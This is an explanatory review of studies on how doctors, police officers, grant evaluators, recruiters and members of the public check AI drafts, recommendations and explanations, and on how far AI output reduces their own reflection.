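Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch serious errors in drafted replies to patients. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. In a simulation, each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

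- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

According to Epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address each error. Fifteen missed the ketoacidosis. The physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, so close to 13 must have missed each of the other three errors. Only one physician corrected all four.

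For each faulty draft, seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent it without any edits. At least four others must therefore have edited it but left the error in.

The drafts left out warnings about the blood clot and the ketoacidosis, and they contained a misspelt drug name and outdated vaccine advice. Yet the physicians missed all four errors at similar rates. This suggests that many of them weren't reading closely, since a careful reader can catch a misspelt drug name without having to notice what the draft left out. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' attention may have slipped because most of the drafts were fine.

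Afterwards, 19 of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them and 16 said they reduced mental effort. Fifteen considered them safe to use, but at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a patient a reply with an error in it.

The experiment had no group of physicians who wrote their replies without AI drafts, so nobody can tell how many of the errors the drafts caused. Some physicians might have given outdated vaccine advice on their own, or mistaken the child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. The study was also small, and no real patient depended on the answers. It is unclear whether faulty drafts are as common in practice as the four in 18 used in the study. Rarer errors would mean fewer dangerous replies, but doctors might also catch a smaller share of them.

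Biro and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that a doctor's review is an unreliable safeguard. Their evidence for the reflection claim is weaker, because testing it here requires a comparison with people working alone.

### Whose reply is it?

Two other studies did make that comparison. In the first, from 2024, Chen and colleagues had six radiation oncologists reply to questions from invented cancer patients. The same doctors also edited replies drafted by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the doctors' own replies, according to Mass General Brigham, the US hospital group where several of the researchers worked.

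Trust in AI can't be the whole explanation. The doctors did not know whether a person or GPT-4 had written the drafts, and they mistook GPT-4's work for a person's in 31% of cases. A colleague's draft might have influenced them just as much. They may also have kept GPT-4's extra explanations because they thought patients would benefit from them. Still, the doctors judged that 7.1% of the drafts could endanger a patient if sent unedited, most often because GPT-4 had left out advice to seek urgent care.

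In the second study, by Sharma and colleagues, nine ophthalmologists in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o directly, and a third told the AI what to change.

| | From scratch | Direct editing | Instructing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the doctors changed | – | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
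| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Average length | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Ratings of "harmful" | 14 | 7 | 5 |

The lengths of the answers are consistent with doctors treating the draft as a default. Doctors who wrote their own answers kept them short, and several complained that the AI's were too long, but when doctors could edit the drafts directly, they left three-quarters unchanged. The average times imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each unchanged draft, which is enough to read its roughly 60 words and do little more.

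The drafts did improve the answers, though. Other doctors, who did not know how each answer was written, rated both kinds of AI-assisted answer as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. A doctor who accepted a draft after 21 seconds was often right to do so. Doctors writing alone worried about forgetting things, and that worry was justified for lists of dos and don'ts.

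One surgeon also pointed out that a hospital wants its doctors to give the same advice about when to come back after an operation. This is a fair argument for defaults, but it works best when somebody at the hospital has chosen them. The advice to wait one week before washing one's head came from GPT-4o rather than anyone at the hospital, and a surgeon who would have said two weeks left it unchanged.

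*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI drafts are from what clinicians would write. The researchers started from 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a rural US health system and evaluated AI models on about 700 messages. Software compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had already written and estimated how much someone would have to add and delete to make the draft match the reply. No clinician edited the drafts, although Dartmouth's press release can be read as saying they did.

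By this measure, the best models would save clinicians 25% to 26% of their editing, slightly more than the 24% they would save by using another clinician's reply as the draft. Good doctors answer the same message differently, so a draft that is far from what a particular doctor would have written isn't necessarily wrong.

Some of the differences do look like faults. Three small models with no special instructions tended to give a medical assessment where a clinician would have asked about symptoms. They asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies, and gave an assessment in 89%, compared with 34% for clinicians.

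If doctors insisted on the replies they would have written themselves, they would have to rework most of each draft. The ophthalmologists in Sharma and colleagues' study left most drafts unchanged. The two results come from different doctors and questions, so they are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that doctors accept and send many replies they would not have written.

### When people do intervene

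Doctors rewrite much more when ambient AI systems listen to a consultation and draft the note for the medical record. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 62,811 sections of AI-drafted notes with the versions that clinicians at University of California Health signed. On average, clinicians deleted 3.4 sentences from each section, added 2.6 and reworded nearly one.

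The researchers examined hedging, words such as "likely" and "may" that show how sure the writer is. In the text that clinicians reworded, 4,803 sections gained hedging where there had been none, and 3,135 lost all of theirs. The most common substitution replaced "likely" with "possibly". Such a change may affect what the next doctor does, so it's hard to argue that these clinicians simply approved what was already written.

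But the study does not show why they made the changes. In earlier interviews, clinicians said that hedging also protects them legally. About 90% of sections had no hedging-related rewording, which could mean that the AI expressed the right degree of certainty or that nobody considered whether it had.

These clinicians probably edited more heavily because they had heard the patient and usually formed a view before the draft appeared, so they had something to compare it with. A doctor who opens a patient's message and an AI reply together may not have a view of their own yet.

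In live trials of drafted replies, clinicians also intervened more than Biro and colleagues' participants did. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of them before sending. Studies that count edits can miss decisions to ignore a bad draft and start afresh. Real patients and liability probably also make people more careful.

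This care takes time. The review found that drafts didn't consistently save time, though many clinicians felt less burdened. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds a message and says the mental effort of reviewing drafts may cancel it out. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of Seegmiller's co-authors, guesses that drafts won't help much until doctors have to edit less than 30% of the content. Drafts that good would also give doctors less reason to read closely.

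### Police reports

In the United States, AI also drafts police reports. The best-known product is Draft One, made by Axon, the country's largest supplier of body cameras. It turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report, which the officer reviews and signs. Prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers may later rely on the report, which can affect whether someone goes to prison.

Like the doctors with their consultation notes, the officer was there and can compare the draft with memory. But because the system works from audio, the report will omit anything the officer saw that nobody mentioned, unless the officer adds it. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Stanley (2026), who works for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that companies selling police technology have an interest in keeping unflattering details about their own products out of reports. Stanley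 does not claim to have caught a company doing this.

Little is publicly known about how carefully officers review these drafts. The most famous error comes from Heber City, Utah, where a camera picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and the AI wrote that the officer had turned into a frog. The department kept using AI and added more review, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026). The article notes that such an absurd mistake is relatively harmless because everyone notices it. A reviewer could much more easily miss the error if a draft said a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he had reached "toward" it.

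Axon claims that Draft One halves the time needed to write a report, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). However, *From Weapons to Events* (2026) cites an independent randomised trial in which a tool that drafted reports from body-camera audio made no difference to completion time. Quality may improve slightly. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), the developers of another system had experts compare 113 pairs of reports without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. The assisted reports scored significantly higher on two of six measures, including terminology (4.20 against 3.97). Neither finding shows whether officers catch the AI's mistakes.

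Outsiders have had trouble finding out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reviewed public records and concluded that Draft One seems deliberately designed to avoid audits, according to Techdirt's *Axon's Draft One Is Designed To Defy Transparency* (2025).

By the end of 2025, two states had passed laws on AI-written police reports. Utah requires a disclaimer on reports that contain AI-generated text, and officers must certify that they checked the reports for accuracy, according to EFF. California's SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026, goes further. Every page must name the AI program and state that AI wrote the report in full or in part, according to LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025). Police must also keep the first draft for as long as the final report and record who produced it and from which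 footage, according to the California State Senate. An analysis for the California State Assembly had warned that officers who trust AI too much may review reports less critically.

Elsewhere, police have begun using AI to draft reports before legislatures have regulated it. A small but growing number of Michigan departments use AI drafts, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026). Prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in written narratives, Grigg reported in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (2026).

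### Why counting edits doesn't measure reflection

Because the first draft is kept on file, a lawyer in California can see exactly what an officer changed. The amount of editing may not show how much the officer thought, though researchers often use a similar measure for doctors because software records edits automatically.

Suppose two doctors each review 100 drafts, ten of which are faulty. The first edits 40 drafts, mostly to soften the tone, and fixes three of the faulty ones. The second edits only ten drafts but fixes nine of the faulty ones.

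Something similar happened with the audio descriptions. By Do and colleagues' measure, people contributed 33% of the final version when they started from the worse drafts and 7% when they started from the better ones. The extra work on the worse drafts was more cleanup than harder thinking, since 83% of the deletions removed things that nearby descriptions already covered. Yet the people with the worse draft were the ones who nearly all missed the baking powder. Do and colleagues suggest that the extra correcting may have led people to leave such gaps unaddressed.

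Important edits can also be tiny. Correcting the origami instruction meant changing "45" to "90", and a doctor can turn a probable diagnosis into a possible one by changing a single word. If a draft is good, someone who reads it closely and someone who doesn't read it at all will both leave it unchanged.

Time spent is a slightly better guide, because nobody can read a long report in three seconds. But typing takes time too, and in Do and colleagues' data, people who changed more also took longer. A long session may therefore only mean that the draft was bad.

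Williams recommends measuring how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Researchers can do this only if they know where the errors are, as Biro and colleagues did. These rates measure vigilance, though, and a doctor can spot a misspelt drug name without considering what the patient needs. To find out whether a reply reflects the doctor's own judgment, researchers also need to know what the doctor would have written without the draft, so Chen and colleagues asked for the doctors' own replies first.

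Courts will rarely have anything like that for a police report. The saved draft may show that an officer changed two words, but not whether the officer checked the rest against what they remembered.

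## Do AI recommendations and explanations make evaluators more careful?

The grants officer's assistant could also recommend funding or refusing each application and briefly explain why. People who build such features hope the explanations will make her more careful. If the assistant recommends refusing application 17 because its budget leaves out staff pay, she can check the budget. If staff pay is there, she has caught a mistake that she couldn't have seen from the recommendation alone.

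But she may not open the budget. She has 23 more applications to get through, and the sentence about staff pay sounds as if it came from someone who had read the application. It also gives her something to put in the refusal letter. If she doesn't check the budget, the explanation only gives her another reason to agree with the recommendation.

Research from before chatbots leaned towards this second prediction. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) cites five papers as evidence that explanations did little to stop people relying too much on AI. When the AI was wrong, people still made worse decisions on average than they would have without it. The paper suggests that people mostly decide by mental shortcuts and that explanations don't change this.

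Language models explain their recommendations in ordinary prose, whereas older systems often gave rules or lists of important features. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* that the same text-generating process produces both the recommendation and the explanation, and that the explanation may not describe how the model reached its recommendation. The officer can check whether the budget includes staff pay, but not whether missing staff pay was the reason the assistant recommended rejection.

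### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

Lane and colleagues ran an experiment with a task similar to the officer's job. MIT Solve holds yearly competitions for projects that tackle social problems. In 2024, 228 evaluators screened 48 real proposals for its global health equity challenge, making 3,002 decisions. Seventy-two evaluators were experts (MIT Solve staff, sponsors or reviewers), and 156 were screeners from the wider community. They used a standard rubric to decide whether each proposal was good enough for the next round. Some criteria were objective, so a reader could verify them, and others were subjective.

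The experiment had three conditions:

- no AI
- a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal
- the same recommendation with written reasons

A random draw assigned each evaluator to two of these conditions.

Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without it. They agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time, whether or not it gave reasons, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the paper's 2026 version by the technology consultancy Okoone. Evaluators working without AI matched GPT-4's verdict 54% of the time, so the recommendation seems to have changed roughly one decision in five.

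When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on a subjective criterion, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they saw its reasons. This was true of both experts and non-experts. Seeing reasons made little difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal or failing it on an objective criterion. To check a claim that a proposal "lacks originality", an evaluator has to judge the proposal herself, whereas she can look up whether it names a partner clinic.

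Lane and colleagues also tracked evaluators' mouse activity as a rough measure of engagement. When GPT-4 recommended failure on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had seen its reasons. But when it recommended failure on subjective grounds, evaluators who engaged more were more likely to agree with it, particularly if it had given no reasons. Perhaps they were looking for their own reasons to support its recommendation.

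The study did not assign evaluators to click more, so this result does not show that clicking changed their decisions. Some may have clicked because they already disagreed and wanted reasons to say so. Still, on subjective criteria, evaluators who clicked more followed the AI's recommendations more often, which is evidence against treating activity as a sign of independent thought.

### Did the decisions get better?

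Following the AI more often is a good thing if the AI is right. On this point the researchers' account has changed.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* that people given AI recommendations, with or without reasons, outperformed those without AI, and that adding reasons brought no further improvement. According to Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the 2026 version of the paper finds that only recommendations without reasons improved decision quality, even though people complied more with those that included reasons.

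The 2026 version compares evaluators' decisions with the judgment of four human experts. By that standard, seeing reasons led evaluators to pass fewer weak proposals but reject substantially more good ones. The researchers say that reasons suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person notices that a recommendation is wrong and overrules it. Yet the evaluators who clicked most overruled GPT-4 more often when they saw reasons. Both findings can be true, because reasons may lead most people to check less while helping the few who still check.

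Wrongly rejecting a proposal is the more serious mistake at this stage, because evaluators can weed out a weak proposal in the next round, but probably nobody will look again at a rejected one. In fraud detection, by contrast, an explanation that makes people more suspicious might be useful.

It is harder to tell how much worse the explanations made decisions. Neither Wright nor Okoone reports how much recommendations without explanations improved decisions, or how often each type of error occurred. Even if recommendations alone beat no AI and explained recommendations don't, that doesn't show that recommendations alone reliably beat explained ones. The explained ones could fall in between, too close to either for the experiment to detect a difference. That would also make the two versions of the paper easier to reconcile. The trial was planned for around 400 participants, according to its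 entry in the AEA RCT Registry, and a larger group might have settled the question.

The benchmark is also the opinion of four experts, who may have been wrong about some of the projects. Lane and colleagues note that the quality of a creative idea can be hard to measure even after someone has carried it out. GPT-4 is also long out of date. A newer model would probably make fewer bad recommendations, but its explanations for the bad ones might be more persuasive.

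In this experiment, AI recommendations improved the screening. The written reasons, which were supposed to help people catch the AI's mistakes, did not add to the improvement and may have cancelled it.

### Reliance on right and wrong predictions

Tasks with known answers avoid the problem of the benchmark. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online for *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Some predicted from a table of facts whether a person earned more than a certain income, and others predicted whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

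The explanations appeared word by word to encourage people to read them. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that more persuasive explanations would lower accuracy, but they found no detectable difference in accuracy between the four groups (F(3, 312) = 0.91, p = 0.44). The groups did differ in how often people followed the AI (F(3, 312) = 3.15, p = 0.03). Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions.

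People can rely on AI more without doing any better. If an explanation persuades someone to accept one more correct prediction and one more wrong one, her score stays the same. To improve it, the explanation would have to help her tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made people worse at this, and slower.

The type of explanation had a small effect on reliance, accounting for about 3% of the variation. The participants were laypeople with little at stake. None of them worked without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the predictions themselves helped.

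In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, who work at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, studied professionals instead. They had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points, the specialists had to choose between two defensible methods. A coin flip, which the specialists did not know about, decided which method the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

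Participants went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant no influence. Afterwards, more than half said the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both methods were defensible, so no specialist made a mistake by agreeing with the agent. But being able to give one's reasons is part of deciding deliberately, and these specialists could give reasons that they would probably not have given if the coin had landed the other way. An organisation that asks its staff to justify their decisions may therefore learn little about how they reached them. The agent always gave arguments for its recommendation, so the experiment does not show whether a recommendation alone would have had the same influence.

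### Why better AI can mean less effort

If a recommendation is usually right, checking it usually wastes time. In the 2022 paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua turned this observation into a model and tested it on recruiters. The experiment did not use a chatbot, and its results are now of historical interest, but the logic applies to any adviser.

In the model, a candidate is good with probability p and otherwise bad. The AI gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1, and a number a measures how precise the AI is. If a is 1, the score is worthless, and as a grows, good candidates get scores closer to 1 and bad ones closer to 0. After seeing the score, the recruiter should believe that the candidate is good with probability

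P(good | s) = p·sᵃ⁻¹ / [p·sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − p)·(1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹]

She can then follow the score, or put in effort C to study the application and be certain of getting it right. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, so she studies the application only if her chance of error would otherwise be greater than C.

Take p = 0.5, C = 0.15 and a score of 0.8. If a is 2, the candidate is good with probability 0.8. The risk of error is 20%, so the recruiter reads the application and gets it right. If a is 3, the same score means a probability of 0.94. The risk is now only 6%, so she skips the reading and is occasionally wrong. Over all possible scores, the model gives these results:

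| | Less precise AI (a = 2) | More precise AI (a = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Applications she studies | 70% | 32% |
| Wrong decisions | 2.25% | 2.59% |
| Cost of effort and errors per 100 applications | 12.75 | 7.44 |

The better AI leads to more wrong decisions, but the last row shows that the recruiter is acting sensibly. She makes slightly more errors and saves a great deal of work, so she has chosen well by Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's standard of minimising the effort of deciding and the harm from errors together. Her employer may disagree, since it bears the cost of a bad hire and doesn't do the reading.

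The model assumes that a person who makes an effort is always right, which overstates the value of human effort. Dell'Acqua acknowledges this, and says that the tension would remain if effort made people more accurate but not always right.

In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés for a job that required mathematics. The résumés came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skill, so Dell'Acqua knew which candidates were strong. Recruiters received help from a perfect AI, a high-performing AI, a lower-performing AI or no AI, and they knew which kind they had.

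Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. Recruiters with the worse AI spent longer on each résumé, were less likely to pick the recommended candidate automatically, and improved with practice. This is more direct evidence for the reflection claim than agreement rates, because Dell'Acqua observed the recruiters' effort.

Experienced recruiters drove the result, though, and they did worse than inexperienced recruiters when they had the higher-quality AI. Their willingness to think for themselves, and not simply inattention, hurt their performance here, because overruling a perfect AI can only make decisions worse.

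Later work still finds this problem but does not recommend using worse AI. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that more reliable AI can make it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. If an AI fails once in a thousand cases, a reviewer has to read about a thousand cases to find one failure, and an employer has to make that worthwhile. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, November 2026) describes an MIT model that identifies when an assistant is likely to make a team more or less accurate, and how to intervene. On this view, AI's effect on the people checking it depends on the situation, and better AI does not always make the team worse.

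### Choosing not to see the reason

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study skipped work that seemed unnecessary. People may also skip an explanation because they would rather not know what is in it. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, tested this with 2,512 people who acted as loan officers, as Rand (2026) reports in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*.

Participants reviewed real loan requests in pairs. Each applicant was unemployed and had asked for $10,000 to live on. Participants saw each applicant's income, race, gender and family size. In each pair, an algorithm rated one applicant's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the algorithm or override it and approve both loans. Before deciding, they could look at an explanation of the rating, which might reveal that race or gender had influenced it.

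Many participants chose not to see the explanation for the AI's prediction, most often when their own bonus depended on whether the borrower repaid. Harvard Business School's account of the study describes people who were happy to use the prediction but avoided the explanation when money and fairness conflicted.

The bonus was randomly assigned, so it probably caused the extra avoidance. The motive is less certain. Chan describes people as "strategic, motivated, and sometimes willfully ignorant", and someone who wants the bonus has a reason not to find out that she is earning it through discrimination. Alternatively, someone who is paid for repayment and sees a 90% risk of default may skip the explanation because she expects to follow the algorithm regardless. But a rating that depends on race might also predict repayment poorly, so even a selfish participant had some reason to look at the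 explanation.

On either reading, these people were free to reflect, unlike a doctor with a full inbox or an evaluator whose AI draft omits the alternative. More time or a better draft might help the doctor, but a loan officer who doesn't want to know why the algorithm flagged an applicant can leave the explanation closed no matter how much time she has. Justin Fox, who cancelled the humanities grants, could also have opened any of the applications.

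AI makes this kind of avoidance easier because it can provide a decision without the reasons for it. A loan officer who rejects an applicant on her own judgment may deceive herself about why, but she must have some reason. With an algorithm, she can follow a recommendation to reject without looking at the reason. The experiment therefore gives only qualified support to the claim that AI erodes reflection, since some participants did not want to reflect and could use the algorithm as a respectable way to avoid it.

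Reading an AI's explanation may not improve evaluators' decisions. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues in which an AI predicted from short biographies whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Explanations highlighted the words behind each prediction. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the highlighted words concerned gender, such as "he" or "she", than when they concerned the job. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

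*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a better result for parole decisions, where explanations about fairness made people's decisions fairer. The researchers simulated both the AI's advice and the explanations so that they could control how biased each recommendation was. They acknowledge that this limits how well the findings apply to real systems. Explanations may help more when they address the fairness of a recommendation than when they list suspicious words and leave the reader to work out whether they matter.

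### When explanations help

Explanations are most useful when checking them is easier than solving the problem. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they stand to gain. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) summarises their five studies, in which 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how much people over-relied on the AI.

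This would account for some of the earlier failures. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading comprehension experiment in which people could check the AI's answer by doing the exercise themselves or by working through its summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, so it isn't surprising that people accepted the answer.

Ruth Cohen and colleagues found a similar contrast between two tasks, according to SmarterArticles. In one experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right. Adding a human expert's explanation raised the score to only 55.5%, while adding a language model's explanation raised it to 72.5%. These last people did better than the AI, so they must have rejected a good number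 of its wrong answers.

In another experiment, 27 people worked on visual puzzles that involved completing a pattern of shapes. They got 37.0% right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy.

A reader can check a claim about a logical argument by rereading the argument. Checking a verbal claim about a pattern of shapes is harder, because she has to turn the words back into shapes, which is most of the work of solving the puzzle. But the two experiments also used different models and styles of explanation, so ease of checking may not fully explain why their results differed.

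Cohen and colleagues have become more cautious about their findings. The most striking result in their paper, first titled "The Persuasion Paradox", came from a third experiment, also on visual puzzles. People who saw an explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while people who saw only the model's estimate of its chance of being right corrected 37.5%. In August 2026 the researchers gave the paper a more neutral title and reported that the differences in error correction were not statistically significant (p = 0.055).

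To improve people's judgments, an explanation also has to contain information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether a text was positive or negative. The explanations added almost no useful information to what people had already taken from the text, so there was little reason to expect better judgments. Marusich and colleagues' explanations may have had the same weakness, since GPT-4o's explanations were based on facts that participants could see in the table.

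People who say explanations make AI output easier to check may not be checking it more carefully. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a small study of people who mark brief arousals in sleep recordings, participants rated the AI's output easier to validate with explanations than without (8.8 against 7.8). One said the explanations sped up the work because "you can rely very much on the AI" to have marked whatever mattered, which sounds more like trust than checking. Another said the explanations led people to question their own decisions again.

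Finally, readers' ability to check a reason depends on what they know. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which laypeople and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. When the AI was right, a written explanation improved laypeople's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the answer alone did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% with the answer alone. Many also became more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

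The physicians were better at resisting bad explanations. Explanations did not make them more accurate than the AI's answer alone did. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. But their confidence matched their accuracy more closely with explanations, so they had a better idea of which diagnoses to doubt.

MIT Solve's experts had no such advantage over the other evaluators. They counted as experts because of their connection to the organisation, so they may not have known much about the health problem a given proposal addressed. The reasons also swayed them on subjective criteria, where even a specialist may have no facts to check.

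## How much do people reflect when an AI answer is at hand?

Most of the doctors and evaluators described so far saw the AI's output whether they wanted it or not. Chatbot users usually have to ask for an answer, so they can think first or not ask at all. Researchers have studied this choice mainly with short puzzles that have known answers, because a wrong answer to a well-made puzzle can show that someone didn't stop to think.

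### Intuition, deliberation and a third system

Psychologists often divide thinking into two kinds, which Daniel Kahneman made famous as System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast, automatic and nearly effortless. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and people tend to avoid using it. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), the marketing researcher Gideon Nave illustrates the difference with two calculations. Anyone can add two and two without trying. Most people could also multiply 1,347 by 12, but they may not bother unless someone pays them or they enjoy arithmetic.

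On this account, reflection usually starts with a doubt. A person thinks of a quick answer and works the problem through if something about that answer seems wrong, but otherwise keeps it.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, add a System 3 to the fast, intuitive System 1 and the slow, deliberate System 2. System 3 is reasoning done outside the head, in an AI system. Asking a chatbot takes little effort, like System 1 thinking, but the answer reads as if someone had worked it out, like the product of System 2. An answer that comes with reasons may therefore prevent the doubt that would otherwise have prompted a person to think.

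Shaw and Nave distinguish between offloading work to an AI, where the person keeps thinking about the problem, and surrendering to it, where the person does not. They can't observe this difference directly, so they infer it from what people do when the AI is wrong. They count people who accept the wrong answer as surrendering, and people who reject it and answer correctly as offloading.

It is debatable whether a chatbot counts as a third system of thinking alongside intuition and deliberation. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that even the two-system account is simplistic and has critics. Their experiments are informative either way, because they measure what people answer with and without a chatbot.

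### What it takes to override an intuition

The experiments used a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the decision researcher Shane Frederick published in 2005. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Most people think of 10 cents first. To see that this is wrong, they only have to check it: if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10, and the two together cost $1.20. To find the right answer, call the price of the ball x. The bat then costs x + 1, so

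x + (x + 1) = 1.10

which gives 2x = 0.10, and the ball costs 5 cents.

The arithmetic is easy and checking the answer is even easier, but it is hard to suspect that 10 cents needs checking. If a chatbot also gives 10 cents, with a sentence of explanation, a person who first thought of that answer has less reason to check it.

### A chatbot that was secretly wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers. Participants typed their answers to seven questions of this kind. Those with AI had a chat window running GPT-4o, which they could use as much or as little as they liked. It talked normally about other subjects, but hidden instructions made it answer the question on the screen with either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, and a short justification.

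The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, 238 of whom could use the chatbot. They opened it on slightly more than half of the questions. After opening it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong.

People without AI got 45.8% of the questions right. With AI, accuracy rose 25 percentage points, to 71.0%, on questions where the chatbot was set to be right, and fell 14 points, to 31.5%, where it was set to be wrong. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 15 points.

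People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77.0% on average compared with 65.3% for those without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked about confidence after each question and again found that people were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right. More confident answers were still more likely to be correct, but confidence was a poor guide to whether the chatbot had misled people.

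Many of the 80% who followed wrong answers would have made the same mistake alone, since people without AI got more than half of the questions wrong. The 14-point loss is a better measure of the chatbot's effect. It is an average over all the questions where the AI was set to be wrong, including the 47% where people didn't open the chat. If the chatbot affected only people who opened it, the loss among them was about 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or 27 points. So out of 100 people who opened the chat and received a wrong answer, about 80 followed it, and about 27 made a mistake they would otherwise have avoided.

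For the claim that AI makes people reflect less, 27 is the more relevant number, because people who would have written "10 cents" without the chatbot wouldn't have reflected either way. Even 27 may understate the lost reflection, because when the chatbot was right, people who copied its answer look the same as people who worked it out.

### Why the paper gives both 80% and 73%

Shaw and Nave also report that people surrendered, giving the AI's wrong answer as their own, on 73.2% of the trials where they opened the chat and the AI was wrong. This figure pools all three experiments, including the groups that had a time limit or earned money for correct answers. The 79.8% figure counts the same kind of trial but comes from the first experiment alone. In the pooled data, people corrected the AI on another 19.7% of these trials and gave a different wrong answer on the remaining 7.1%.

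Of the questions where the chat was set to be wrong in the first experiment, people opened it on 52.8% and accepted its wrong answer on about 42%. The two figures above don't mean that three-quarters or more of people accept whatever AI tells them.

### Time pressure

In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each question. Everyone could use the chatbot except on one baseline question, where the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%.

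Correct chatbot answers made up for much of this. When the chatbot was right, accuracy among people who used it at least twice was 80.0% without a time limit and 71.3% with one, so rushed people with a correct chatbot did far better than unhurried people with no chatbot. When it was wrong, the same users' accuracy fell from 20.4% without a time limit to 12.1% with one.

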